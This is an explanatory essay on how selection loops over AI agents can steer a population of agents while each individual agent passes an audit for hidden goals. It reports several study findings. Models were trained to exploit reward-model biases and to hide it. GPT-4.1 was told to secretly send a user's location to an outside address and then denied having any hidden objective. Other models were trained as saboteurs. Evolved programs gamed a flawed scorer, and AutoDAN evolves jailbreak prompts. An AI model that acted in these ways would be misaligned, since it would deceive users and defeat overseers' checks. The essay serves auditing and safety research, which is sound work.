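# Why auditing individual AI agents for goals can miss optimisation performed by the population's selection loop

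## What a selection loop does and what an audit looks for

AI agents are programs built around a language model that carry out tasks on their own, often with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Developers usually try several versions of an agent, measure how each performs, drop the weak ones and build the next batch from altered copies of the strong ones. This repeated cycle is called a selection loop, and in some systems software runs all of it automatically. Each version of an agent in the loop is a variant, and variants may differ in their prompts, code, tools or weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model responds).

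Safety researchers mostly examine one system at a time, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues observed in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). A single-agent audit looks for hidden goals or behaviours in one agent by questioning it, testing its behaviour or inspecting its internals. A selection loop acts on a whole population and on what changes in it from one generation to the next, so auditing each agent separately may not reveal what the loop is doing.

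### One cycle of the loop

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection loop small enough to follow by hand, in which twenty agents sell answers to arithmetic questions. The agents all run on the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every task. The researchers began with a two-sentence prompt about working for an arithmetic-answering service and had the model rewrite it into twenty different starting versions.

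In each round, every agent receives the same question, for instance (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submits a number. Scores are kept in money. Each agent starts with a balance of 1,000 units and earns 100 for each answer, right or wrong. In one version of the market, it also pays a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. Another version charges for the length of the output and ignores errors. With the fine, an agent that always answers wrongly loses 400 a round and goes below zero in its third round, while an agent that is right four times in five breaks even on average.

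The program removes any agent whose balance has fallen below zero. To replace it, the program picks a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round played and instructs Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the parent's prompt with variation. In this mutation step, the model may add or drop sentences, impose new constraints or change the framing. The result becomes the system prompt of a new agent, which enters the market with 1,000 units. Under the fine, the program removes 0.74 agents a round on average, so a 25-round run replaces only eighteen or nineteen agents.

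Nobody tells the agents the payment rule or that they can go bankrupt. They get no feedback on their answers and carry no memory from one round to the next. The model also has no information about the market when it rewrites the prompts.

Selection needs three conditions, which Pilgrim and colleagues take from the biologist Richard Lewontin's 1970 work: variation, heredity and unequal copying (which they call "differential propagation"). Mutation supplies the variation, both when the researchers create the first twenty prompts and each time a new agent enters. Copying supplies the heredity, because each new prompt is a rewrite of a particular parent's prompt. The rewrite has to stay close enough to the original that the offspring of an accurate agent tends to be accurate too; otherwise selection would have nothing to build on. Copying is unequal because the program uses the score to remove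 bankrupt agents and to choose parents from the top five. The rules for removing agents and choosing parents, together with the way the program alters each copy, make up the replacement rule.

Pilgrim and colleagues removed the third condition and kept the others in a neutral control, a run of the same loop in which two randomly chosen agents disappear each round and parents are drawn at random from the whole population. Prompts still vary and offspring still resemble their parents. Any change in such a run comes from chance or from a bias in the rewriting model, which might, for example, make every prompt a little longer, and not from selection.

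The terms fitness and lineage come from biology. An agent's fitness is the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, counting a survivor as one copy of itself. Fitness depends on the score but is not the same as the score. The most profitable agent in the market has no better chance of becoming a parent than the fifth most profitable, and in a round without bankruptcies every agent has a fitness of exactly one. The Price equation, a formula from evolutionary theory, connects differences in fitness to changes in the population's average. A lineage is an agent together with all its descendants. Lineages die out even when nothing favours one over another. In the neutral runs, an average of only 6.7 of the twenty founding lineages were still present at the end, so a fall in the number of lineages is poor evidence of selection on its own. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses "lineage"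 similarly, for a population of copies of one agent that all face the same decision, and the growth of that population measures how well its way of deciding does.

### Where such loops run

The loops with the clearest commercial record search for computer programs. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve works in generations. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it selects some of the better-scoring programs and feeds them to a language model, which writes altered versions for an automatic evaluator to score. The removal step appears in *ThetaEvolve* (2025). When the database of programs is full, the system ranks them by measures such as score or diversity and deletes some. Google opened AlphaEvolve to all its cloud customers in July 2026. Customers supply a starting program and a script that scores the candidates, as Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius explain in *Solve harder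 problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (2026). The payments company Klarna used it on a machine-learning pipeline and went through nearly 6,000 candidate programs in three weeks. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes the system as a core component of Google's infrastructure and credits it with part of the circuit design of the next generation of AI chips. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) cites similar systems built by others, including ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve and the open-source OpenEvolve.

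Most of the variants in these searches are ordinary programs, such as forecasting routines or cache management rules, which nobody would audit for hidden goals. The searches show that selection loops are in routine use, but they are weaker evidence about what selection does to agents.

The variants in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) are agents. The system starts with a single coding agent, which rewrites its own code while the underlying language model stays fixed. In each of 80 iterations, the system picks a parent from an archive. Agents with higher benchmark scores and fewer working children are more likely to be picked. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and writes it into its code to produce a child. The system then tests the child and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code. Over the run, scores on SWE-bench,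 a benchmark of repairs to real software, rose from 20% to 50%.

This loop differs from the arithmetic market in two ways that matter for an auditor. First, low scorers stay in the archive, each with some chance of becoming a parent, so the unequal copying comes almost entirely from the choice of parents rather than from removal. Second, the agents see their results and have the explicit job of doing better, so an auditor who questioned one would find it trying to improve a coding agent.

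Changing only the code around a model can produce large gains. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the same approach by letting agents learn from the records of other lineages. They raised a fixed open-weight model's score on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks in several programming languages, from 50.8% to 93.3%. This kind of loop changes the agent's code, so an auditor who compared the model's weights before and after the run would find them identical.

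Evolving prompts takes fewer resources than evolving code. PromptBreeder and EvoPrompt, which Pilgrim and colleagues name as forerunners of their market, evolve prompts to score highly on a chosen type of task. AutoDAN evolves prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, a survey by Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), gives population-based methods like these their own heading and describes self-improving agents as moving from research prototypes into deployed systems. Population-based training applies a similar cycle to neural networks while they are being trained.

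A selection loop can also run without software controlling it. Suppose a firm tries out several customer-service agents, shuts down those that lose money and writes new ones by adapting the prompts of those that earn it. The firm has carried out every step of the arithmetic market, and Pilgrim and colleagues say their design is meant to capture this dynamic. Hammond and colleagues say that AI also faces selection pressure when developers and users discard and replace agents based on their performance after release. In 2025 they wrote that this could become more relevant, and it is hard to say how many firms now do it systematically. Replacing agents only amounts to "market evolution" if it meets the conditions for selection. A firm that replaces a failed agent with an unrelated product from another supplier has copied nothing, and without heredity improvements cannot accumulate.

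Hammond and colleagues use "selection pressure" broadly, to include gradient descent, the standard training method, which adjusts one model's weights in small steps to reduce its error. They compare gradient descent to the development of a single organism. They compare the evolution of a species to the choices developers, consumers and regulators make about which models to use, ban or copy. A selection loop corresponds to the evolution of a species, because it needs a population whose members leave different numbers of copies.

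### Goals, traits and the sheepdog

An auditor who examines an agent for hidden goals is looking for outcomes that the agent represents and chooses its actions to bring about. If a man goes out for milk, his goal explains the trip, and anyone who knows it can predict that he will walk on to the next shop if the first is shut. Hidden goals worry safety researchers because an agent that has one may behave well in every test and then take a route to its goal that no test had offered. So auditors ask the agent about its aims, set up situations in which the agent could advance a concealed aim, or examine the model's internal activity for traces of one.

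A trait is any measurable feature of an agent's behaviour. A taxi driver's average speed is a trait, and a passenger can measure it with a stopwatch and a map without knowing what the driver wants. In the arithmetic market, an agent's traits include its share of correct answers and the number of tokens (word fragments) it writes per answer.

Optimisation is a process that reliably moves a system, from many starting points, toward outcomes that rank high on some measure. A marble released anywhere on the inside of a mixing bowl ends up at the bottom. The measure in this case is lowness, and nothing in the marble represents the bottom of the bowl. This definition lets us establish whether a process optimises before we ask the harder question of whether anything in it has a goal, though some readers will find it too broad. It excludes change that doesn't reliably lead toward such outcomes. Lin,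 Deng and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction for agents that modify themselves in *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems*. They require the modifications to follow some signal of success, so an agent that just adds every conversation to its memory does not qualify.

Animal breeding shows most clearly that a population can be optimised for something its members need not have as a goal. A sheepdog breeder who wants good herding breeds from the dogs that gather a flock well and sells the others as pets. Good herding is a criterion that the breeder applies from outside to decide which dogs have pups. A dog may want to chase sheep, please the shepherd or get its dinner. It need not want to be a good herder, and it has no notion of a breeding programme, yet after enough generations the dogs herd better than their ancestors did.

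The comparison with dog breeding is imperfect in two ways that matter for AI. First, a breeder has a goal even if the dog does not, whereas nobody picks out the good agents in the arithmetic market. The experimenters wrote a payment rule and a replacement rule and let them run. Second, breeding has changed the dog itself. An observer can find the urge to stalk and circle in an individual border collie, and it is there because generations of breeders favoured dogs that had it. Experiments are needed to show whether selection on AI agents produces similar traits in individual agents, and how strong the selection has to be to do so.

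Every agent in a population can pass a single-agent audit, with no mistake by the auditors, while the loop steers the population. Steering here means optimising at the level of the population, so that from many different starting mixes of variants, the mix shifts toward outcomes that rank high on some measure. Clean audits of every agent therefore leave open whether the loop is steering, though this doesn't tell us how often clean audits and steering occur together. Steering also need not be harmful, since a loop that breeds ever more accurate arithmetic agents fits the definition.

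## How scoring and replacement steer a population

The average behaviour of a population of agents can change because some agents leave more copies than others, or because copies behave differently from the agents they came from. The Price equation, which George Price worked out for evolutionary biology around 1970, splits any change in an average into these two parts.

### The Price equation

The derivation takes a few lines of algebra, and *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (Frank, 2012) presents it in much the same form. Variant $i$ has population share $q_i$, trait value $z_i$ and fitness $w_i$. A bar marks the population average, so the average trait value is $\bar z = \sum q_i z_i$ and the average fitness is $\bar w = \sum q_i w_i$.

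In the next generation, the descendants of variant $i$ make up a share $q_i' = q_i w_i / \bar w$ of the population. Their average trait value is $z_i'$, which may differ from $z_i$ because copying introduces changes. Each share $q_i'$ groups agents by parent, so a careless agent copied from a careful parent counts toward the careful parent's share.

The change in the average trait is $\sum q_i' z_i' - \sum q_i z_i$. Adding and subtracting $\sum q_i' z_i$ gives

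$$\Delta \bar z = \sum (q_i' - q_i)\, z_i + \sum q_i' \,(z_i' - z_i)$$

The first sum holds each variant's trait fixed and lets the shares change. The second holds the shares at their new values and lets the traits change. Putting $q_i w_i / \bar w$ in place of $q_i'$, and writing $\Delta z$ for the difference between copies and parent, produces the usual form:

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar w} + \frac{\mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)}{\bar w}$$

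The covariance in the first term is positive when agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, negative when they tend to leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference on average. This term is the effect of selection. It applies to any measurable trait, including one that nobody scores and that rises only because it is correlated with a scored trait. The second term is the average change introduced by copying, weighted by fitness because a change in a prolific agent's copies appears in more of the next generation.

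The equation is an identity, so it holds for every population, and some biologists count this against it. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it the mathematical equivalent of a tautology. Frank had already used the same word and stands by it, but he defends the equation as a way to separate selection from everything else that can happen to a population. Someone overseeing a selection loop can use it rather like bookkeeping. If they record which agent came from which and measure the trait in both generations, the two terms must add up to the change that occurred. The equation can't be used to explain why some agents left more copies, or to predict whether they will do so again.

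### Two variants and a safety check

Suppose a firm uses agents that should run a safety check before each action. Variant A skips the check 1% of the time and variant B 10%. B finishes its jobs sooner and scores better, and each B agent leaves 1.5 copies for every copy an A agent leaves. B starts at 10% of the population, and every copy behaves exactly like its parent.

The average skip rate starts at 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10%, or 1.9%. With A's fitness set at 1 and B's at 1.5, the average fitness is 1.05. B's share in the next generation is therefore 0.15 / 1.05, or 14.3%, which raises the average skip rate to 2.29%.

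The Price equation gives the same answer. The average of fitness times skip rate is 0.9 × 1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.5 × 10 = 2.4, and the product of the two averages is 1.05 × 1.9 = 1.995. The covariance is the difference, 0.405 percentage points. Dividing it by the average fitness, 1.05, gives a rise of 0.386 points, from 1.9% to 2.29%. The equation's second term is zero because copying doesn't change the skip rate.

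| Generation | B's share of the population | Average skip rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 1.90% |
| 1 | 14.3% | 2.29% |
| 2 | 20.0% | 2.80% |
| 3 | 27.3% | 3.45% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 4.24% |
| 5 | 45.8% | 5.12% |
| 10 | 86.5% | 8.79% |

The average passes 5% in the fifth generation and reaches about 8.8% after ten, though no agent has changed. Every agent in the tenth generation is an exact copy of one of the two original variants. The average rises fastest between the fifth and sixth generations, when A and B are about equally common. As A dies out, the covariance shrinks toward zero, and the average can't exceed 10% unless copying produces a variant that skips even more checks.

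The constant ratio of 1.5 is an assumption. The Price equation covers one generation at a time, so projecting it forward requires the fitnesses for each new generation. If customers noticed the skipped checks and complained, B's advantage could disappear.

Copying can also work against selection. Suppose that rewriting B's prompt tends to restore some of the missing checks, so that B's copies skip 8% of them instead of 10%. Selection still adds 0.386 points in the first generation, but the second term is now 0.1 × 1.5 × (−2) / 1.05, or −0.286 points. The average rises only to 2.0%, so an observer who looked only at the average would think the loop had almost no effect.

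There is good evidence that language models introduce a bias of their own when they rewrite programs. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make chains of 300 successive alterations to a small program that controlled a character moving on a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the alterations returned to a program structure that had already appeared in that chain. A conventional operator, which replaces a random part of the program with random code, showed no comparable narrowing. The study examined the programs' structure and not their behaviour, so it is unclear how far an agent's conduct would drift in the same way. But a population may converge on one kind of agent because of the copying model rather than the score, which is a reason to run a neutral control.

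### When the lineage and the agent come apart

In the safety check example, selection favours whichever variant scores better. It can also favour a mixture of behaviours that would be a poor choice for any one agent. Thomas Brennan, Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao describe such a case in *Alignment by Socialization* (November 2026).

In their model, all the copies in a lineage face the same choice in each generation between completing a task and observing a rule of conduct. The environment rewards the task for every copy in 80% of generations and the rule for every copy in the other 20%. Copies that took the rewarded action each leave a fixed number of copies, say two, and the others leave none.

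An agent concerned only with its own success would always choose the task and would succeed 80% of the time. If every copy in a lineage does this, the lineage doubles each generation until the environment first rewards the rule instead. The whole lineage then dies out, on average in the fifth generation.

Suppose instead that a share $f$ of the copies chooses the task. The lineage then changes size by a factor of $2f$ when the environment rewards the task and $2(1-f)$ when it rewards the rule. Because these factors multiply over time, the long-run growth rate depends on the average of their logarithms:

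$$0.8 \log 2f + 0.2 \log 2(1-f)$$

Long-run growth is highest at $f = 0.8$, where the lineage grows by about 21% a generation. A 95/5 split yields only about 5%, because the rare bad generation destroys nearly the whole lineage, and an even split keeps the lineage at a constant size. With the 80/20 split, a copy succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, which is lower than the 80% it would have at $f = 1$.

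The result depends on all copies facing the same outcome. If the environment drew a separate outcome for each copy, good and bad outcomes would balance out within every generation, and always choosing the task would be best for the lineage too. When the outcome is common to all copies only half the time, the best share is 88%. Brennan and his co-authors also assume that a copy that makes the wrong choice leaves no descendants. Agents in the arithmetic market share conditions, since they all get the same question, but a new agent can survive a wrong answer. The pressure toward a mixture should therefore be weaker there.

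As with the sheepdogs, no copy needs to want the lineage to grow for the 80/20 split to win.

### Selection without foresight

A selection loop runs the agents and records what happens, so it doesn't have to predict which actions will lead to an outcome, as a person who wanted that outcome would. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves*, a LessWrong essay by DragonGod, gives this as the main reason a selection process can pursue a measure so consistently. Predicting an action's distant effects takes a lot of computation and is often impossible. In the essay's example, a child who stubs a toe avoids doing it again because it hurts, without considering how an injured foot might affect having children later. The child feels pain because evolution favoured ancestors who did.

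The economist Armen Alchian made the same argument about firms in his 1950 article "Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory". He argued that firms face too much uncertainty to know which decision will bring the most profit, but those that do make a profit survive, whatever their reasons for acting. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which had petrol stations. An economist who knew where the petrol was could predict which road would still have cars on it, without knowing anything about the drivers' plans. Alchian also noted that firms copy the visible habits of successful ones, which passes those habits on as heredity would, something filtering alone doesn't do.

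A loop that scores agents on actual consequences can only use those that arrive before the next round of replacement. If skipped safety checks cause one serious accident a year and the firm replaces agents every week, B can take over the population long before an accident lowers its score.

Foresight can also enter a loop through the copying step, even though scoring and replacement need none. In textbook evolution mutations are random, but a language model that rewrites a program draws on what it has learned about programs. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) examined the paths of such searches and found that the better models act as local refiners, making small, sensible improvements to promising candidates. Novel rewrites were often a sign that a search was failing. In the arithmetic market, the model had little basis for foresight because nobody told it how the market paid.

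The amount of selection a loop applies in one step is usually measured in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. If only one agent in $2^n$ survives to leave copies, that is $n$ bits of selection, as one commenter under DragonGod's essay puts it. Keeping the best half gives at most 1 bit, and keeping the best quarter gives at most 2. These are maximums because scores are noisy. An agent may reach the top quarter through luck, and selecting for luck does not improve the next generation.

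The first generation of the safety-check example involves far less selection than a strict best-quarter rule. Relative entropy, a measure of how far one set of shares has moved from another, is 2 bits for the strict rule and only 0.013 bits for the move from 10% to 14.3%. Small steps in the same direction add up, though, and after ten generations the total shift is 2.3 bits. A stricter loop would change the population much faster. If the firm ranked its agents by speed without error and kept only the fastest quarter, B's share would rise from 10% to 40% in the first round and to 100% in the second.

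### Whether "optimiser" is only a metaphor

Someone may object that a selection loop is just a procedure, and that calling it an optimiser implies that it has a mind. Biologists have long had a similar argument about evolution. In his 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, the philosopher Samir Okasha examines what he calls agential thinking, which describes evolution in terms of agents, interests and goals. One version treats an organism as an agent with a goal such as reproduction, which Okasha thinks can be justified when the organism's traits work together toward a single end. He finds it much harder to defend another version, which treats natural selection itself as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses between designs.

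Okasha's caution also applies to selection loops. Nothing in the safety-check example has the goal of skipping checks, and it would be a mistake to ask what the loop will try next if the firm blocks it. But saying that a loop optimises is a claim about where the population ends up, and changing the starting mixture tests that claim. With the same fitnesses, B becomes the majority in the twelfth generation if it starts at 1%, and it reaches 98% after ten generations if it starts at 50%. The population ends up in the same place from any mixture that contains some of each variant, which is enough to meet the definition of optimisation.

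DragonGod's essay distinguishes two senses of "optimise". A system optimises behaviourally if it moves to unlikely states that rank very high or very low on some simple measure. It optimises mechanistically if it searches through options and evaluates the measure on each. A program such as AlphaEvolve does both, since it scores every candidate. "Optimiser" therefore describes a software loop more literally than it describes natural selection, where nothing computes fitness. The firm that drops its loss-making agents without much of a system is closer to natural selection.

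Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, offers a mathematical reason for taking the word literally. Starting from the Price equation, he derives a general form for a single step of improvement:

$$\Delta\theta = \mathbf{M}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b} + \boldsymbol{\xi}$$

Here $\theta$ is the set of traits or parameters that change, and $\mathbf{f}$ is the slope of performance with respect to each of them. $\mathbf{M}$ rescales the step, $\mathbf{b}$ covers changes from other sources, such as biased copying, and $\boldsymbol{\xi}$ is noise. For a population under selection, $\mathbf{M}$ describes how much the traits vary and how they vary together. Other choices of $\mathbf{M}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ give gradient descent, Newton's method and Bayesian updating. Almost no one considers it a metaphor to say that gradient descent optimises,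 and a selection loop has the same mathematical form.

This argument does not show that every selection loop is an optimiser, so each loop has to be checked individually. Frank describes his law as a way of dividing up change, not as an empirical hypothesis, and it also applies to a neutral control in which nothing is optimised. Some selection loops may not optimise either. For example, three negotiating agents might earn their scores by playing against one another, where the first beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first. Whenever one becomes common, the agent that beats it starts to spread. Their shares of the population can cycle indefinitely, with strong selection at every step but no fixed measure that keeps rising.

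### Evolutionary search against independent sampling

Someone could also accept that selection loops optimise but object that they do so weakly. Researchers have tested this by comparing evolutionary search with independent sampling, in which a language model writes many programs from scratch and the researchers keep the best one. Sampling has plenty of variation and one large round of selection at the end, but no program inherits anything from another, so the comparison shows what repeated copying adds.

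Scoring and replacement add little on several tasks. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) gave each method $20 of model use on each of nine mathematical problems. Independent sampling matched or beat the evolutionary system ShinkaEvolve on four of them. A second baseline, which shows the model a random selection of earlier programs that ran without crashing, matched or beat it on six. Both baselines also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten optimisation problems from programming contests, where every method got 50 programs per problem.

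The mathematical comparison uses only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem because the runs were expensive, and single runs can mislead. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, ran three evolutionary methods forty times each on five tasks. On one task, planning cheap data transfers between cloud servers, the method that ranked last based on one run ranked first based on forty.

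Gideoni and colleagues also searched for agent designs, which is closer to the loops that matter for auditing. Each design was a sequence of calls to a small language model that answered questions from a mathematics competition. The designs picked by evolution and by sampling each lost more than ten points of accuracy between the questions used for selection and a fresh set, while a simple majority vote lost about five. After ten evaluations of each design, ShinkaEvolve's had a 49% chance of beating the sampled one. With so few noisy tests, selection had depended largely on luck.

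Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, made a larger comparison that corrected for token use. When an evolutionary method asks for a new program, it sends the model the current program and some of its predecessors, so each attempt used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample. The comparison replayed 600 runs, with forty runs of 200 steps for each pairing of three methods and five tasks. With tokens held equal, evolution's margin over independent sampling was 5% or less in 12 of the 15 pairings, and in one of these sampling was slightly ahead. In the other three the margin was 23% to 28%. All three involved the Heilbronn problem, which asks for points to be placed in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible.

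These margins probably understate what evolution can do. Sampling had almost stopped improving by the end of the comparison while evolution was still improving, so Oved and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. The margins also depend on the model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in place of GPT-5 mini, evolution's margin averaged 30% on the three systems tasks and was over 50% on the data-transfer task.

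Other experiments find a clear benefit from inheritance. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, tested the simplest form of the loop. In each round the model proposes 64 or 512 edits to the best program so far, and the highest-scoring edit replaces that program unless it scores lower. Keeping one candidate out of 512 is up to 9 bits of selection per round. With the same number of model outputs, this loop beat independent sampling at packing circles into a square and on an Erdős problem about overlapping functions, but there was no significant difference on a third problem. The circle-packing run set a new record among published methods after fourteen rounds. Each method had only three runs, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

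*Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Zhan Shi, 2026) provides the most direct test of inheritance. Its 1,750 runs on nine tasks compared editing the best prompt or program so far with editing the original each time. Editing the best one raised accuracy on unseen questions by an average of 0.238, on a scale from 0 to 1, across the seven main tasks. It did better even when the other method was given a summary of every failure and the inheriting method was given only four failures. Most of the tasks favoured inheritance by design, because the starting prompt left out rules that the model had to infer from its mistakes. Inheritance also changed which mistakes the model was shown next, so the gain does not come from selection alone.

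Together, the results suggest that loops help when improvements build on one another and add little when the model can write a good answer in one attempt. Even successful searches may build on only a few successive edits. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* traced the ancestry of the best program in 121 runs of 100 steps each. The median line of descent was six edits long on mathematical tasks and four on programming contests, and most of each run went into branches that contributed nothing to the best program. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer, because a loop that builds on so few edits is less likely to reach behaviour far outside what the model would produce on its own.

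These comparisons are less reassuring about steering, because nearly all of them measure the best program found, while the Price equation concerns the average, and the two can move in opposite directions. Beck and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, which score many slightly altered copies of a model's weights and shift the weights toward the better ones. On circle packing, this raised the average score of the model's output, as selection would, but lowered the best score, so it failed as a way of making discoveries.

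A population can move a long way without any real progress, as it did in the transaction-scheduling task that Oved and colleagues studied. One evolutionary method appeared to beat sampling fivefold, but they then found that its best program scheduled only 3 of 300 transactions and the scorer had accepted it. Excluding such programs reduced the advantage to 2%. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all exploited the same flaw in the scorer, and more than a third of all candidates scored at that level.

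## Why an audit of each agent can come back clean

To test how well an audit works, researchers need a model whose hidden goal they already know. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues made one for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), as part of a blind "auditing game" in which one team trains a model to pursue a secret objective and other teams try to discover it. Later studies of audit tools mostly reuse this model or plant something in a model of their own.

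The secret objective was to get high scores from a reward model, the program that grades a language model's answers during training. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues describe two stages of training. The model first learned from documents about an invented academic paper, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. These included harmless biases, such as one towards chocolate in recipes, and harmful ones, such as one against telling people to see a doctor. Further training then taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so. Auditors who noticed the chocolate still had to work out that the model was trying to get high scores from a reward model. Three of the four human teams did so, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench*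 (2026).

### What each tool can find

The simplest way to audit an agent is to ask about its aims, but the answer is only as reliable as the agent is honest. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, gave GPT-4.1 secret objectives to pursue alongside its ordinary work. In one task it had to organise a day trip to a national park while sharing the user's location with an outside email address. The researchers told it to keep the second objective confidential, and it never admitted to having a hidden objective when they asked. An agent with no hidden objective would truthfully give the same answer, so a "no" doesn't help an auditor tell the two apart.

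Behavioural tests measure how often an agent shows a behaviour that the auditor must choose in advance, such as flattering its users. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an AI agent that writes such tests from a researcher's description. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with a planted behaviour from models without it. A behavioural test is useful even if an agent has no hidden goal, because it measures the behaviour whatever the cause. It therefore has a better chance than the other tools of detecting a trait that selection is spreading.

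Investigator agents are AI agents that run a more open-ended search. They talk to the target model, form hypotheses about it and check them, often with extra tools. Anthropic's investigator found the secret objective of the model from the original auditing game in 13% of attempts. Single investigators tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and pooling the findings of many raised the rate to 42%. Another Anthropic agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

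A blind audit gives some idea of what this kind of search finds when a model is benign. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. The auditor identified all five models correctly, including the two benign ones, and was more than 97% confident about the three saboteurs.

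One of the benign models had written a false and misleading report while acting as a monitor, and the auditor put the benign models' chance of sabotage below 50% but well above zero. Without the human, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs, although none of them had been trained to hide what they did.

Researchers can also train a model to report on itself. Li and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 770 short exchanges in which it answered a factual question, sometimes wrongly, and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. The training exchanges didn't mention hidden objectives, but afterwards the model reported its own almost every time. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose from 0 to 0.98. Agents given only the user's task falsely reported a hidden objective in 0–1% of cases, so this method nearly always gives a correct clean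 result when an agent has no hidden objective. The test was easier than most audits, though, because the secret objective was written in the model's instructions rather than learned in training.

An introspection adapter is a small set of extra weights that lets a fine-tuned model describe, when asked, the behaviours it learned in training. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied one to a replica of the model from the original auditing game in *Introspection Adapters*. The model reported 16 of the 52 biases, compared with 2 without the adapter, but it never stated the objective behind them. When a model has none of the behaviours that the adapter learned to report, it tends to report behaviours it doesn't have.

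An adapter also adds little in a loop like the arithmetic market, where agents differ only in their prompts, which auditors can read directly.

The last group of tools reads a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a second model, the oracle, to answer questions about activations. In one test, the models being examined gave hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model. Its answers are often wrong, and it tends to answer even when its confidence is low. An auditor who asks it what an agent is secretly trying to achieve may therefore get an answer whether or not the agent has a secret aim.

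Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words, without being given a question about it, and another copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the more the description must have captured. With these descriptions, investigators could identify the objective from the original auditing game without seeing the training data, which they could not reliably do with earlier tools.

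The descriptions contain false statements, including invented details about the text the model has just read, but they tend to get the general theme right. For an agent with no relevant goal, they should mostly describe its task. The method also works for agents that differ only in their prompts, because different prompts produce different activations.

### The AuditBench results

Results from one planted objective may depend on how the researchers planted it, so Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a much larger set of 56 models with 14 planted behaviours, and released it in February 2026. Some of the behaviours are close to goals, such as trying to make users emotionally attached or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. Others are habits, such as inventing citations or getting peppier as a conversation goes on.

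Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Both models in each pair learned from examples of how to avoid confessing, and one also got a penalty for confessing.

The investigator, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, talked to the target model, used whatever tools it had and finished with ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour. The researchers tried 13 sets of tools, with 16 runs for each combination of model and tools, for a total of more than 11,000 runs.

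| What the investigator had | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Chat and transcripts of automated probing | 30.9% |
| Chat and forced openings | 51.6% |
| Chat and simulated user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and raw text completion | 58.0% |

The three best tools get the target model to write something other than a normal reply. The model continues a piece of raw text, writes the user's next message, or carries on from an opening the auditor has inserted at the start of its reply. These tools needed a helper model to supply many different starting texts. When the investigator had to write the starting texts itself, the tools did no better than ordinary chat.

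White-box tools, which read or alter a model's internals, did worse than the best black-box tools, which only use its inputs and outputs. White-box tools helped most on models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, where their average success rate was 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat. On the models with the stronger training against confessing, they did slightly worse than chat. Honesty steering, a white-box tool that pushes the activations in a direction associated with honest answers, lowered the success rate on AuditBench as a whole.

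Success rates varied widely between targets, which the averages don't show. Raw text completion succeeded in 86.6% of runs on the easiest group of models. On the hardest group, which were trained on conversations and penalised for confessing, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Newer tools have improved on these results a little. Shenoy and colleagues gave the same kind of investigator an introspection adapter and reached 59%, compared with 53% for the next best tool they tested. But Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for text completion, so the adapter's real lead may be very small. Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found in *WaXup* that adapters quickly memorise the models they train on. Adding blends of those models to the training set raised the rate of correct self-reports on AuditBench by 4.7 points.

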